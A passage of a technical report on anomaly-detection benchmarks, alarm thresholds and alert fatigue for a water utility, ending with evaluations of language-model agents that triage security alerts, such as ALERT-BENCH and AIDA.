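| Anomaly Transformer, a more elaborate network | 2024 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| VACE, learned comparison with normal windows | 2026 | – | 0.48 |
| LEAP, prediction of hidden parts plus comparison | 2026 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

In a 2024 comparison, principal component analysis (PCA), a technique more than a century old, beat every neural network tested on single-channel data and tied with the best of them on data with several channels. The simple methods ran fastest and the pretrained models slowest.

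Qiu and colleagues reached broadly similar conclusions a year later using 1,635 single-channel series and 29 multi-channel datasets. Methods without deep learning did well on single-channel data, while both deep learning and simpler machine learning methods did well on multi-channel data. Pretrained models performed relatively poorly. As in the earlier benchmark, neural networks were better suited to detecting point anomalies, and simple methods to detecting anomalous sequences.

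The 2026 results weaken the case for simple methods. On multi-channel series, VACE scores 0.48 and PCA 0.31, a gap too large to dismiss, and LEAP reports a further gain. Some caution is still sensible because the published scores come from different implementations, and LEAP's come from its own developers. Researchers have also had two years to design methods with these public series in mind, so part of the improvement may not carry over to other data.

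Averages also hide large differences between datasets. On data from a simulated spinning engine disk, window-based PCA scored 0.03, while KShapeAD, which groups windows by shape, scored 0.89. Two of the multi-channel datasets, SWaT and GECCO, concern water. According to the benchmark's project page, also titled *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), SWaT comes from 51 sensors and actuators in a water-treatment system under attack, and GECCO records drinking-water quality. On SWaT, the autoencoder scored 0.58 and PCA 0.45. On GECCO, PCA had the highest score of any method, but that was only 0.20, and the autoencoder scored 0.05. The final comparison used at most two series from SWaT and one from GECCO, so even a water company can't safely choose a method from these scores.

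### Faults in the test data

Part of the apparent progress of earlier years came from poor test data. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular datasets from Yahoo, NASA and others and found four common faults:

- **Trivial problems.** A single line of standard code could find the anomalies in 316 of Yahoo's 367 series.
- **Too many anomalies.** In some NASA series, more than half of the test data is one continuous anomaly.
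- **Wrong labels.** One Yahoo series has two almost identical dropouts, only one of which carries an anomaly label.
- **Anomalies near the end.** Many series stop when the equipment fails, so a detector can do well by favouring the last readings.

Wu and Keogh used the labels to search for the best settings for each series separately, so their one line of code could not be deployed as a detector. Their result still shows that success on those series is weak evidence for a complicated network.

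Their replacement was the UCR Anomaly Archive, the 250 series used in the *Reverso* test. Liu and Paparrizos object that most real series contain more than one anomaly and that the archive's labels miss other suspicious stretches. Their own collection has a different bias. They created some of its single-channel series by splitting multi-channel datasets and keeping only the channels on which at least one detector had scored well. This removes uninformative channels and bad labels, but probably also some real events that are hard to find. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) excluded all of these split series because counting related channels separately can inflate scores.

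A more serious gap for a water company concerns readings that are wrong only in combination. Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026), in *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, checked 373 labelled anomalies lasting at least ten time steps in eight multi-channel benchmarks, three of them about water. They found none in which the relationship between channels changed while every channel stayed within three standard deviations of its recent mean.

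That test is strict, since a single stray reading on any channel was enough to rule a case out. But in six of the eight benchmarks, at least half of the anomalies had some channel out of range for at least 89% of their length. A high score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice a pump drawing power without moving water. When Pinet and colleagues made artificial data with anomalies of this kind, detectors that treated each channel separately did no better than chance, and a simple linear autoencoder beat two recent advanced detectors.

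### How point adjustment rewards random scores

For years, researchers also used a scoring rule that made weak detectors look excellent. Under "point adjustment", a detector that flags any one reading within an event gets credit for every reading in it. Researchers reasoned that one alert is enough to make a person look.

In this ten-step example, an event lasts from step 4 to step 8. The detector flags step 6, which is correct, and step 10, which is a false alarm:

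| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |
| Detector's flags | | | | | | ● | | | | ● |
| Flags after adjustment | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | ● |

Before adjustment, one of the two flags is correct, and it covers one of the five event steps. Precision is 50%, recall is 20%, and the F1 score is 0.29. After adjustment, five of six flags count as correct and recall is 100%, which raises F1 to 0.91. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives a similar example in which F1 rises from 0.32 to 0.85.

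The rule inflates scores even more when events are long. In a set of 10,000 readings that includes one event of 500 readings, a detector that flags 1% of all readings at random will place about 5 flags inside the event and 95 outside it, for an F1 score of about 0.02. The chance that it flags at least one reading in the event is over 99%, and the rule then counts all 500 as detected. Precision becomes 500 out of 595, recall becomes 100%, and the F1 score rises to 0.91.

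Kim and colleagues demonstrated the problem on real benchmarks in 2022. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that, in their tests, random scores had the highest point-adjusted F1 on most of the datasets, ahead of the leading detectors of the time, but the lowest F1 without adjustment. Point adjustment also distorts comparisons between real detectors. In Liu and Paparrizos' single-channel results, the method with the best point-adjusted F1 ranked fourteenth on VUS-PR, and the method with the best VUS-PR ranked near the bottom on point-adjusted F1.

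Researchers have proposed several replacements. The simplest is PA%K, which adjusts an event only if the detector flagged at least K% of it (*Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models*, 2023). With K at 50, the detector in the ten-step example gets no adjustment because it flagged only 20% of the event, so its F1 score stays at 0.29.

A utility may care more about one prompt alert per event than about flagging half of the event. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a version that gives credit only if the detector raises a flag within the first few steps of an event. It also recommends the composite F-score when one warning during an event is enough. This score combines the precision of individual flags with the share of events caught, and it is 0.67 for the detector in the example.

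*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random scores could still do well under the newer measures. It counted how often a random detector reached at least 90% of the best score among six real detectors on series from the UCR archive. A single random attempt did so on 2% of series under VUS-PR and 11% under affiliation-F1, which rewards flags for being close to an event. But researchers often run a method several times and report the best result. Taking the best of 41 random attempts raised the figures to 8% for VUS-PR and 98% for affiliation-F1.

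VUS-PR is more reliable because a random detector's precision cannot rise far above the share of readings that belong to events, which is typically about 0.3% on these series. VUS-ROC, a related measure that uses the false-alarm rate instead of precision, reached 60%. All six real detectors were fairly simple, so random scores would probably have reached the 90% mark less often against stronger ones. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

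### Leakage between training and test data

A detector can also look better than it is because it was trained on the test data, a problem called leakage. Pretrained models are especially vulnerable, since their training collections include many public series. Liu and Paparrizos tested MOMENT on series that its developers had kept out of its training. Without fine-tuning, its VUS-PR fell from 0.38 on the whole benchmark to 0.12 on the held-out series. KShapeAD, which is not pretrained, fell from 0.40 to 0.32. The held-out series were therefore somewhat harder, but that explains only a small part of MOMENT's decline.

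Leakage can happen without pretraining too. Qiu and colleagues found that some researchers choose a detector's settings using data from the test set. A utility could make a similar mistake by shuffling its readings before dividing them into training and test data. Readings taken 10 seconds apart are often almost identical, so nearly every test reading would have a close copy in the training data. Dividing the data by date avoids this.

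### A selection procedure

The utility can use the benchmarks to list candidate methods, but it should choose between those methods by testing them on its own data, starting with the simplest.

1. **Set aside test data by date.** With a year of readings, the utility could train on the first eight months, choose settings on the next two, and keep the last two for the final comparison. Maintenance records and customer complaints will supply some real events. Engineers should add simulated ones to copies of the data, such as a pressure 0.15 bar too low, a frozen sensor, or two neighbouring sensors that disagree. The last kind fills the gap that Pinet and colleagues found in the public benchmarks.

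2. **Start with fixed limits and an EWMA chart.** Together these cover dangerous values and lasting shifts, and they cost almost nothing to run. Their results are the standard that any other method has to beat.

3. **Add one method at a time, according to what the charts missed.** If they missed disagreements between sensors, PCA on groups that share a pipe is the natural next step. If they missed odd daily patterns, a forecaster or a comparison with stored windows makes more sense. Pretrained models are worth trying on sensors with little history.

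4. **Give every candidate the same number of alerts.** The utility could allow each one 50 alerts a month, then count the events it catches and how quickly it catches them. This keeps the comparison separate from the decision about where to set the real threshold. It should also count the sensors for which a method produces no valid score, as *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) does in its comparisons.

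5. **Use the final two months only once.** *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) follows this discipline, choosing all settings on separate tuning series before it touches the evaluation series. If the utility runs a method with several random starting points, it should report the average and not the best result.

6. **Require a clear win before adding complexity.** If a new method catches two events that the charts missed and loses none, that could easily be luck, since two equally good methods would produce such a result one time in four. With six gained and none lost, the chance falls to 1 in 64. The gain also has to justify the work of retraining the method and explaining its alerts. If it wins on pumps but loses on water-quality sensors, the utility can use it for the pumps alone.

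## Setting the alarm threshold

A fair comparison of detectors gives each one the same number of alerts. Once a detector is in service, the utility decides how many alerts its staff should receive by setting the threshold. A lower threshold catches more events but also raises more false alarms. Because events are so rare, even a very accurate detector can give staff more false alarms than they can handle.

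### Why most alerts can be false

Recall describes how a detector treats events. The false-alarm rate describes how it treats everything else: it is the share of items with no event behind them that raise an alert anyway. An operator looking at an alert wants to know something different, which is how likely it is that this alert is real. That is the precision, and it also depends on the base rate, or how common events are among all the items checked. Bayes' rule connects the four:

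precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all items that contain an event and raise an alert. The bottom adds the share that raise an alert but contain no event.

The example utility scores 1.2 million sensor-hours a day. Suppose that 12 of these reflect an event. That fits the earlier figure of 20 events a month if each event shows up in about 18 sensor-hours, such as six sensors for three hours. The base rate is then 1 in 100,000. With 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the precision is:

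0.00001 × 0.99 ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

Each day the detector raises about 12 true alerts and 12,000 false ones, so only about one alert in a thousand is real.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, much lower than most people would guess, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

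Axelsson applied the same reasoning to a small computer network that produced a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day and ten records per intrusion, and treated each block of ten records as one item to check. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 items, two-thirds of alerts would be real. With 70% recall, 58% would still be real. But with one false alarm per 1,000 items, or 100 a day, only about 2% of alerts would be real, even with perfect recall.

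The false-alarm rate matters just as much for the utility. Perfect recall would add about one true alert every eight days and leave precision at 0.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise precision to about 1%. For half of all alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about as low as the base rate, or 1 in 100,000.

Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests and found that several detectors, including all the anomaly detectors he had results for, had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. Those systems date from the 1990s, and he acknowledged that his base rate was subjective, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare events.

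A false-alarm rate means little unless the supplier says what it is a percentage of. At a promised rate of 0.1%, the utility would get 1,200 false alarms a day if the detector scores the data hourly, but 432,000 if it scores every reading.

### Starting from what people can handle

It is more practical to decide how many alerts the staff can handle and then find the threshold that produces that number. Refineries and power stations have done this for decades. Most of their benchmarks come from EEMUA 191, published by a British-based association of equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2. Both call alerts "alarms".

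The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises the benchmarks, which set a target of about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator's console, or 144 a day, and count more than two per ten minutes as poor. The target is based on the roughly ten minutes an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover.

Published limits vary somewhat. An example table from the equipment maker Emerson sets a target of fewer than 288 alarms a day and an action limit of 432. According to the magazine *Chemical Engineering*, plants often copy their targets from the standards and add their own action limits. The IChemE Safety Centre's figures predate the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024), so a utility should check them against the current text.

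Many plants have missed these targets by a wide margin. A briefing note from the Energy Institute (2011) compares EEMUA's target of 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. However, Reising and Montgomery (2005) found that about a third of 37 refinery and petrochemical consoles met the target in normal operation.

If the example utility has one console and allows 144 alerts a day, 12 of them true, at most 132 can be false. That requires a false-alarm rate of 0.011%, about a ninetieth of the original 1%. Even if recall stayed at 99%, precision would be only 8%. Axelsson, drawing on studies of plant operators, thought most of them would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false.

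The budget of 144 is also probably too generous. It assumes that each alarm has a known response. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out this principle. An alert such as "This sensor looks unusual" has no set response, so somebody has to find out what it means. At the half-hour per alert assumed earlier, 144 alerts would take 72 hours of work a day, or nine people on eight-hour shifts. With one person on duty at all times, a plant could investigate 48 a day. The IChemE Safety Centre itself advises smaller plants and other industries to adjust the benchmarks to their own situation.

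The utility can set the threshold at the 4,032nd highest score from the past four weeks, which would have produced an average of 144 alerts a day. This method needs no assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Demand for water changes with the seasons, so the utility should recalculate the threshold regularly.

### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold will probably reduce recall below 99%, because some real events produce only slightly unusual scores and will be missed as the false alarms are removed.

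A simple model gives an idea of the loss. Assume that the scores of normal hours follow a bell curve, and that the scores of event hours follow an identical curve further to the right. For a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the two peaks must be 4.65 standard deviations apart. Moving the threshold then has these effects:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above normal | False-alarm rate | Recall | True alerts a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
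|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 99% | 11.9 | 12,000 | 0.1% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 94% | 11.3 | 1,200 | 0.9% |
| 3.70 | 0.011% | 83% | 10.0 | 132 | 7% |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 65% | 7.8 | 12 | 39% |
| 4.75 | 0.0001% | 46% | 5.5 | 1.2 | 82% |

By keeping to the budget, the utility therefore misses about one in six of the event hours it would otherwise have caught. Results will probably be worse with real scores. Normal data usually include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, for example during a hydrant test or a holiday, so the utility would need an even higher threshold to reach the same false-alarm rate.

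However, the table counts sensor-hours, while a utility cares about events. A burst main that affects six sensors for three hours gives the detector 18 chances to catch it, and one alert may be enough. The strictest threshold in the table produces about 36 false alarms a month, close to the 35 in the earlier example, where the monitor still caught 15 of 20 events. The detector is most likely to miss events that are faint on every sensor or that affect one sensor for an hour.

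### What happens when there are too many alerts

Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, have the best-documented problem with alert volumes. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), analysed 115 million network alerts from a nine-person team at an American supercomputing centre. Between 2018 and 2022 the team's tools raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. The researchers sorted those from the last 20 months by cause:

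| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Even the figure of 1,114 gives too favourable a picture, because 1,101 of those alerts came from a single break-in. Another attack in the same period raised 12. The third, in which somebody used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, raised one, on a day with 24,921 alerts in total. Staff did not have to read all of these, because software blocked many attackers automatically. The centre runs an unusually open network, so other organisations may see a different mix.

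A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has an innocent explanation. At this centre, 2.7 million of them came from outside firms hired to test its defences. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up and not documented. In this report's terms these are false alarms, but a higher threshold may not remove them because their scores can be very high. For example, a water company that opens a hydrant to flush a main will see a large, genuine drop in pressure, and the monitor needs the maintenance schedule to recognise the cause.

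Benign triggers also explain the best-known statistic on this subject. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs. Its title comes from one analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". That figure is one person's estimate, and it does not measure how often the software is wrong, because the paper concluded that most such alarms were benign triggers. Among the other participants, one found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 legitimate alerts in 200.

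One customer of a monitoring firm sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alert. The analysts could not turn off the rule because it also detected real attacks.

Too many alerts can lead people to dismiss real ones. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A newly installed tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore alerted staff in Minneapolis, who took no action. The researchers suggest that scepticism about alarms may have contributed, but they do not establish that it did.

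Even with time to think, people misjudge alerts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. At that error rate, the utility's staff would wrongly close one or two of its 10 true alerts a day.

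Some evidence suggests that the rarity of real threats itself makes people worse at judging alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues, who trained two groups on simulated alarms. Real threats made up 52% of the alarms for one group and 12% for the other. When both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real, the 52% group caught more threats and mistook fewer false alarms for threats. At the budgeted threshold, about 7% of the utility's alerts would be real, lower than either training rate.

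*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on alert fatigue. It reports that overloaded analysts silence whole categories of alert, skim the queue by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. Attackers can exploit the resulting gaps. The review also found that researchers had tested only a small share of the proposed AI remedies in working SOCs, so there is little evidence that they reduce fatigue.

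### An alarm flood at a refinery

An average alert rate doesn't show how many alerts arrive in the worst hour, when they matter most. The utility could receive 144 alerts in one hour and none for the rest of the day and still meet its daily target. The IChemE Safety Centre's guidance therefore also defines an alarm flood, which begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The Energy Institute's note gives average peaks of 180 to 350 alarms per ten minutes, depending on the industry.

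A flood of alarms contributed to the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a Belgian government summary by Direction risques chimiques, a storm had disrupted the whole refinery, and by late morning staff had shut down every unit but one. In that unit, a low liquid level caused several valves to close. When the level recovered, one valve stayed shut, but the control room display showed it as open. Liquid then overfilled several columns and tanks.

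According to Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*, the operators eventually realised something was wrong and tried to send the excess to the flare, which burns off unwanted material. The flare system overloaded and a corroded pipe gave way, releasing about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid. The explosion injured 26 people, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists excessive alarms among the causes, because they made the operators' response less effective. The screens also lacked an overview of the process that could have helped operators trace the problem to a valve. Poor maintenance, a change to the plant that had not been assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running also contributed, so fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the accident. A summary by the Institution of Chemical Engineers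 recommends limiting the total number of alarms to what the operator can effectively monitor.

### Ways to reduce alerts, and their costs

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce alerts, but it always risks lowering recall. Passing the excess alerts to a language model is also risky. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found that five common approaches each missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found that models often mistook harmless activity for attacks. Four other methods change which alerts reach people.

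**Alerts that share a cause should be grouped.** If a burst main sets off 40 sensors, the operator should receive one alert that lists all 40. Suppose grouping turns the utility's 132 daily false alarms into 30 groups, and its 10 daily true alerts into roughly two groups every three days, one for each real event. The operator then reviews about 31 groups a day instead of 142 alerts. The detector is no worse, but precision falls from 7% to about 2% because each real event now counts only once.

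Grouping alerts can destroy information that an investigator needs. At the supercomputing centre, the software combined repeated scans by one attacker into a single alert and dropped the list of targets. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of alerts. Matching the alerts with separate connection logs raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000, but the centre keeps those logs for only two years. The utility should store every alert within a group. It should also limit groups to sensors on connected pipes, because otherwise an alert about a tampered pump could be grouped with alerts from a burst main across town and missed.

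An alert is worth investigating if the probability that it is real, multiplied by the loss that a prompt response would prevent, exceeds the cost of investigating. If each investigation costs $25, an alert for a fault that would cause $250 of avoidable damage is worth investigating only if the probability is above 10%. If the fault would cause $5,000 of avoidable damage, the probability only has to be above 0.5%. The utility can therefore use a low threshold for chlorine at a treatment works and a high one for pressure on a quiet side street.

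The losses are hard to estimate, and every department has a reason to rate its own equipment as critical. The utility can check the ratings against the IChemE Safety Centre's guideline that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. With a budget of 144 alerts a day, about 7 would be high priority. Many more would suggest that the plant is dangerous or the priorities are wrong. An intruder may prefer equipment with a high threshold, so the utility should also check whether a minor device gives access to an important one.

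Suppose two detectors each have 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and the monitor raises an alert only when both agree. If their errors are independent, recall falls only slightly, to 98%, while the false-alarm rate drops to 0.01%. That is 120 false alarms a day, which would fit the budget.

False alarms from two detectors are rarely independent, though. A hot afternoon raises demand, which disturbs both flow and pressure. If one in ten of the first detector's false alarms also triggers the second, the utility is back to 1,200 false alarms a day. Requiring both detectors to trigger also loses more real events when the detectors are weaker. If each catches 80% of events and their misses are independent, both will catch only 64%. A contaminant that affects only the chlorine reading would never produce a second signal, so the fixed chlorine limit should still raise an alert on its own. Waiting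 for a second hour of unusual readings is another way to require two signals, and it delays every alert by an hour.

**A security operations center (SOC) can rewrite or silence noisy rules, then review them.** *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules caused significantly more work if they did not limit repeated alerts or did not separate successful attacks from failed ones. Broader rules also created more work, though they are meant to catch more kinds of attack. The paper showed that a SOC could still reduce its workload without losing coverage by applying better design principles.

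Dropping failed attacks removes a possible early warning. The attacker whose break-in produced 1,101 alerts had spent the previous day trying to connect to other machines at the centre.

When staff silence a rule completely, they should record who did it and why, and set an expiry date. The process industries call temporary silencing "shelving", and a shelved alarm returns after a time limit. At each review, an engineer can run the silenced rule on the past month's data and examine a sample of the alerts it would have raised. Reviewing 200 rules each quarter at 15 minutes per rule would take perhaps 50 hours, and some of the noise will return.

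### Signs of a bad threshold

A growing queue is the easiest sign to measure. If 160 alerts arrive each day and staff can handle 144, the backlog grows by 16 a day. After a month it reaches 480, and a new alert waits more than three days. A fast-moving fault would be over before anyone opened the alert, even though the average daily workload exceeds capacity by only about 11%. Ndichu and colleagues recommend tracking the share of alerts that nobody has decided on, and whether decisions become less accurate during a shift.

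A short queue can be misleading if staff are closing alerts in bulk. The timestamps will show dozens of alerts closed within the same minute, often with the same comment, or a typical handling time of a few seconds for work that should take half an hour. The utility can give a few closed alerts to a second person who has not seen the first decision, and check how often the two disagree. It should treat disagreements as a problem with the alert load before blaming the employee.

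The number of muted rules is also informative, especially if it rises after a busy period or if nobody remembers why a rule is off. Under the IChemE Safety Centre's benchmarks, performance is poor if more than 20 alarms have stayed active for about a day or longer, or if the ten most frequent alarms make up over 5% of the total. In the second case, repairing a few sensors or rules may help more than moving the threshold for everything.

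When the threshold is too high, staff keep up easily and most alerts are real, but customers report leaks that the system missed. Some of those leaks will have scored just below the threshold, and lowering it would catch similar ones in future. Others will have had ordinary scores throughout. Similarly, four of the eleven successful attacks that Yang and colleagues studied raised no relevant network alert, and in all four the intruder had taken over a legitimate account. To detect events like these, the utility needs a different detector or another source of data.

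## Using language models to investigate alerts

Wherever the utility sets its threshold, someone has to find out what each alert means, which the earlier estimate assumed would take a person half an hour. Much of that work is looking things up. A language-model agent can do this because it can run searches and use the results of each one to choose the next. The agent does triage, which means it makes the first decision on each alert, either closing it or escalating it to a person.

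### How an agent triages an alert

At 03:12, an office laptop sent a 12-byte message to a pump controller. Suppose that a detector scored this connection as unusual and the monitor raised an alert. An agent would work through it roughly like this:

1. **Read the alert.** The agent receives the time, the two machines, the rule that fired and the score.
2. **Search the logs.** It looks for other connections from the laptop that night, earlier contact between the two machines, and other alerts at the same site.
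3. **Weigh the evidence.** A remote login by the on-call engineer at 03:05 would point to maintenance. A run of failed logins would point to an intruder.
4. **Close or escalate.** The agent records its decision and a written reason.

A detector gives only a score, based on the kind of data it was trained on. An agent can also consult records outside that data, such as a duty roster or a maintenance schedule. These records are most useful for explaining alerts with harmless causes, such as a crew flushing a water main. The agent can use them only if somebody connects it to them, and many organisations keep rosters and work orders in separate systems.

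Language models also add a written reason. A member of staff can check a good one in a minute or two, much faster than repeating the investigation, but a model writes just as fluently when it is wrong.

### How widely security teams use them

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Most people use the tools individually and without consistent checks, and Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". The 79% covers any AI tool, so it does not show how many teams let a model close alerts. Only 45% of respondents monitor industrial and other connected equipment even partially, so a water company will find fewer examples to copy.

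Companies that sell these agents report large time savings. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, 40% of respondents have deployed AI in their SOC and 56% are evaluating or piloting it. Among the users, 72% say it has shortened investigations by at least a quarter. With an average investigation of about 75 minutes, the typical saving of a third would free 25 minutes per alert. The time savings are users' own estimates in a seller's survey, and they don't account for accuracy, so an agent that instantly closed every alert would score best.

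Another survey was much less favorable to AI. In the SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report, as described by The Hacker News (2026), about 10% of roughly 200 SOCs said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and the other 71% said some value or none.

All of these figures are opinions, and Ndichu and colleagues found that measurements from working SOCs are scarce. Some tests are tiny. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a triage agent had perfect recall on six invented alerts, compared with 75% for a set of fixed rules. With only six alerts, 75% recall must mean that the rules caught three of four attacks, so the agent caught one more than the rules did.

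### What ALERT-BENCH measured

Tsegai and colleagues ran a far larger test in October 2026 with a benchmark they call ALERT-BENCH. They took public network and server logs with each attack step labeled and replayed four days of them into Wazuh, an open-source system that stores logs and raises alerts. Each investigation starts from a single alert. The agent has to find any further evidence using four kinds of search and a list of machines, without access to the labels.

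The test used 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack and 1,022 from harmless activity. Five common ways of organising an agent each investigated all of them, using the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025:

| Approach | How it investigates | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Runs up to three searches and decides in one pass | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | about 51% |
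| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search, up to five | about 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority decision | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 70.2% |

The two approximate figures follow from other totals in the paper. Using more computation did not improve results. Direct-Prompt performed best and used about 5,000 tokens per alert, while CoVe performed worst and used more than 33,000.

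At the budgeted threshold, the example utility's detector raises about 10 true alerts a day. An agent as accurate as Direct-Prompt would wrongly close four of them. Recall, counted in sensor-hours, would fall from 83% for the detector alone to about 49% for the whole monitor.

Evidence of the attack was available in most cases. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 (88%) were caught by at least one of the five approaches, but only 32 were caught by all five. A team could therefore run all five and escalate every alert that at least one flagged. That would send analysts 342 alerts, 27% of the total, of which 143 would be harmless.

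### Three ways the investigations failed

The most damaging failure was treating an empty search as proof of safety. An empty result shows only that the search found no match. If an agent looks up the laptop by its network address in a log that lists machines by name, it will find nothing, even if an intruder used the laptop. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing.

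This habit is hard to notice because it usually gives the right answer. Across the five approaches, agents closed 1,148 alerts without finding any records. Of these, 937 were harmless and 211 (18%) were attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so finding no records was not evidence that an alert was harmless.

Although some attacks may leave fewer traces and be harder to judge, ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often found no records. On the 120 attack alerts where both methods found records, they made similar decisions, with Direct-Prompt escalating 85 and ReAct 79.

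Self-review did more harm than good. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions when it reviewed its own work, correcting 16 wrong ones and reversing 79 correct ones. CoVe corrected 25 and reversed 132 correct ones. Review made Self-Refine more likely to flag harmless activity, raising its false alarms from 8 to 65, while CoVe became more likely to dismiss real attacks and caught 67 instead of 121. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changed decisions, the agent had found no new records and had only reread the old ones alongside its earlier reasoning.

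The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it. Closing should require more evidence, because a wrong escalation wastes some of an analyst's time, but nobody may ever look at a wrongly closed alert again. The number of searches before the two decisions differed by no more than about 25% in any approach. In four of the five approaches, fewer searches returned results before a closure than before an escalation. Self-Consistency, for example, averaged 2.8 successful searches before closing and 3.7 before escalating. This partly repeats the first finding, since an agent that closes alerts after empty searches will have made fewer successful searches before closing.

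### How AIDA divides the work

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to correct these failures. It splits each investigation among four roles, which share a ledger that they can add to but not rewrite.

- **The Strategist** decides what to search for. After at most five searches it must commit to a proposed verdict and cite the records that support it.
- **The Executor** runs the searches. It is ordinary software with no language model, and it notes whether each search found records, found none or failed to run.
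- **The Adversary** receives the proposed verdict and the records, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It objects if the records contradict the verdict or if something important is missing. It cannot search for itself.
- **The Judge** makes the final decision or orders another round of searching, up to three in all. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To close, it needs either a positive harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete search.

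In one investigation, an address inside the company had logged in to a user's mail account seven times within three minutes. The Strategist proposed escalating the alert, with a stated confidence of 95%, because the logins were too close together for a person. The Adversary replied that no logins had failed or come from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge closed the alert, which was harmless.

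On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the simpler approaches, and only 12 of the 230 alerts it escalated were harmless. Processing each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

If the example utility got the same results, it would pay about $15 a day to have its 142 daily alerts investigated. Staff would receive about 11 of them, which would cut their work from 71 hours a day to less than six. The whole monitor would have a recall of 80%, close to the detector's 83%.

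### How far to trust AIDA's results

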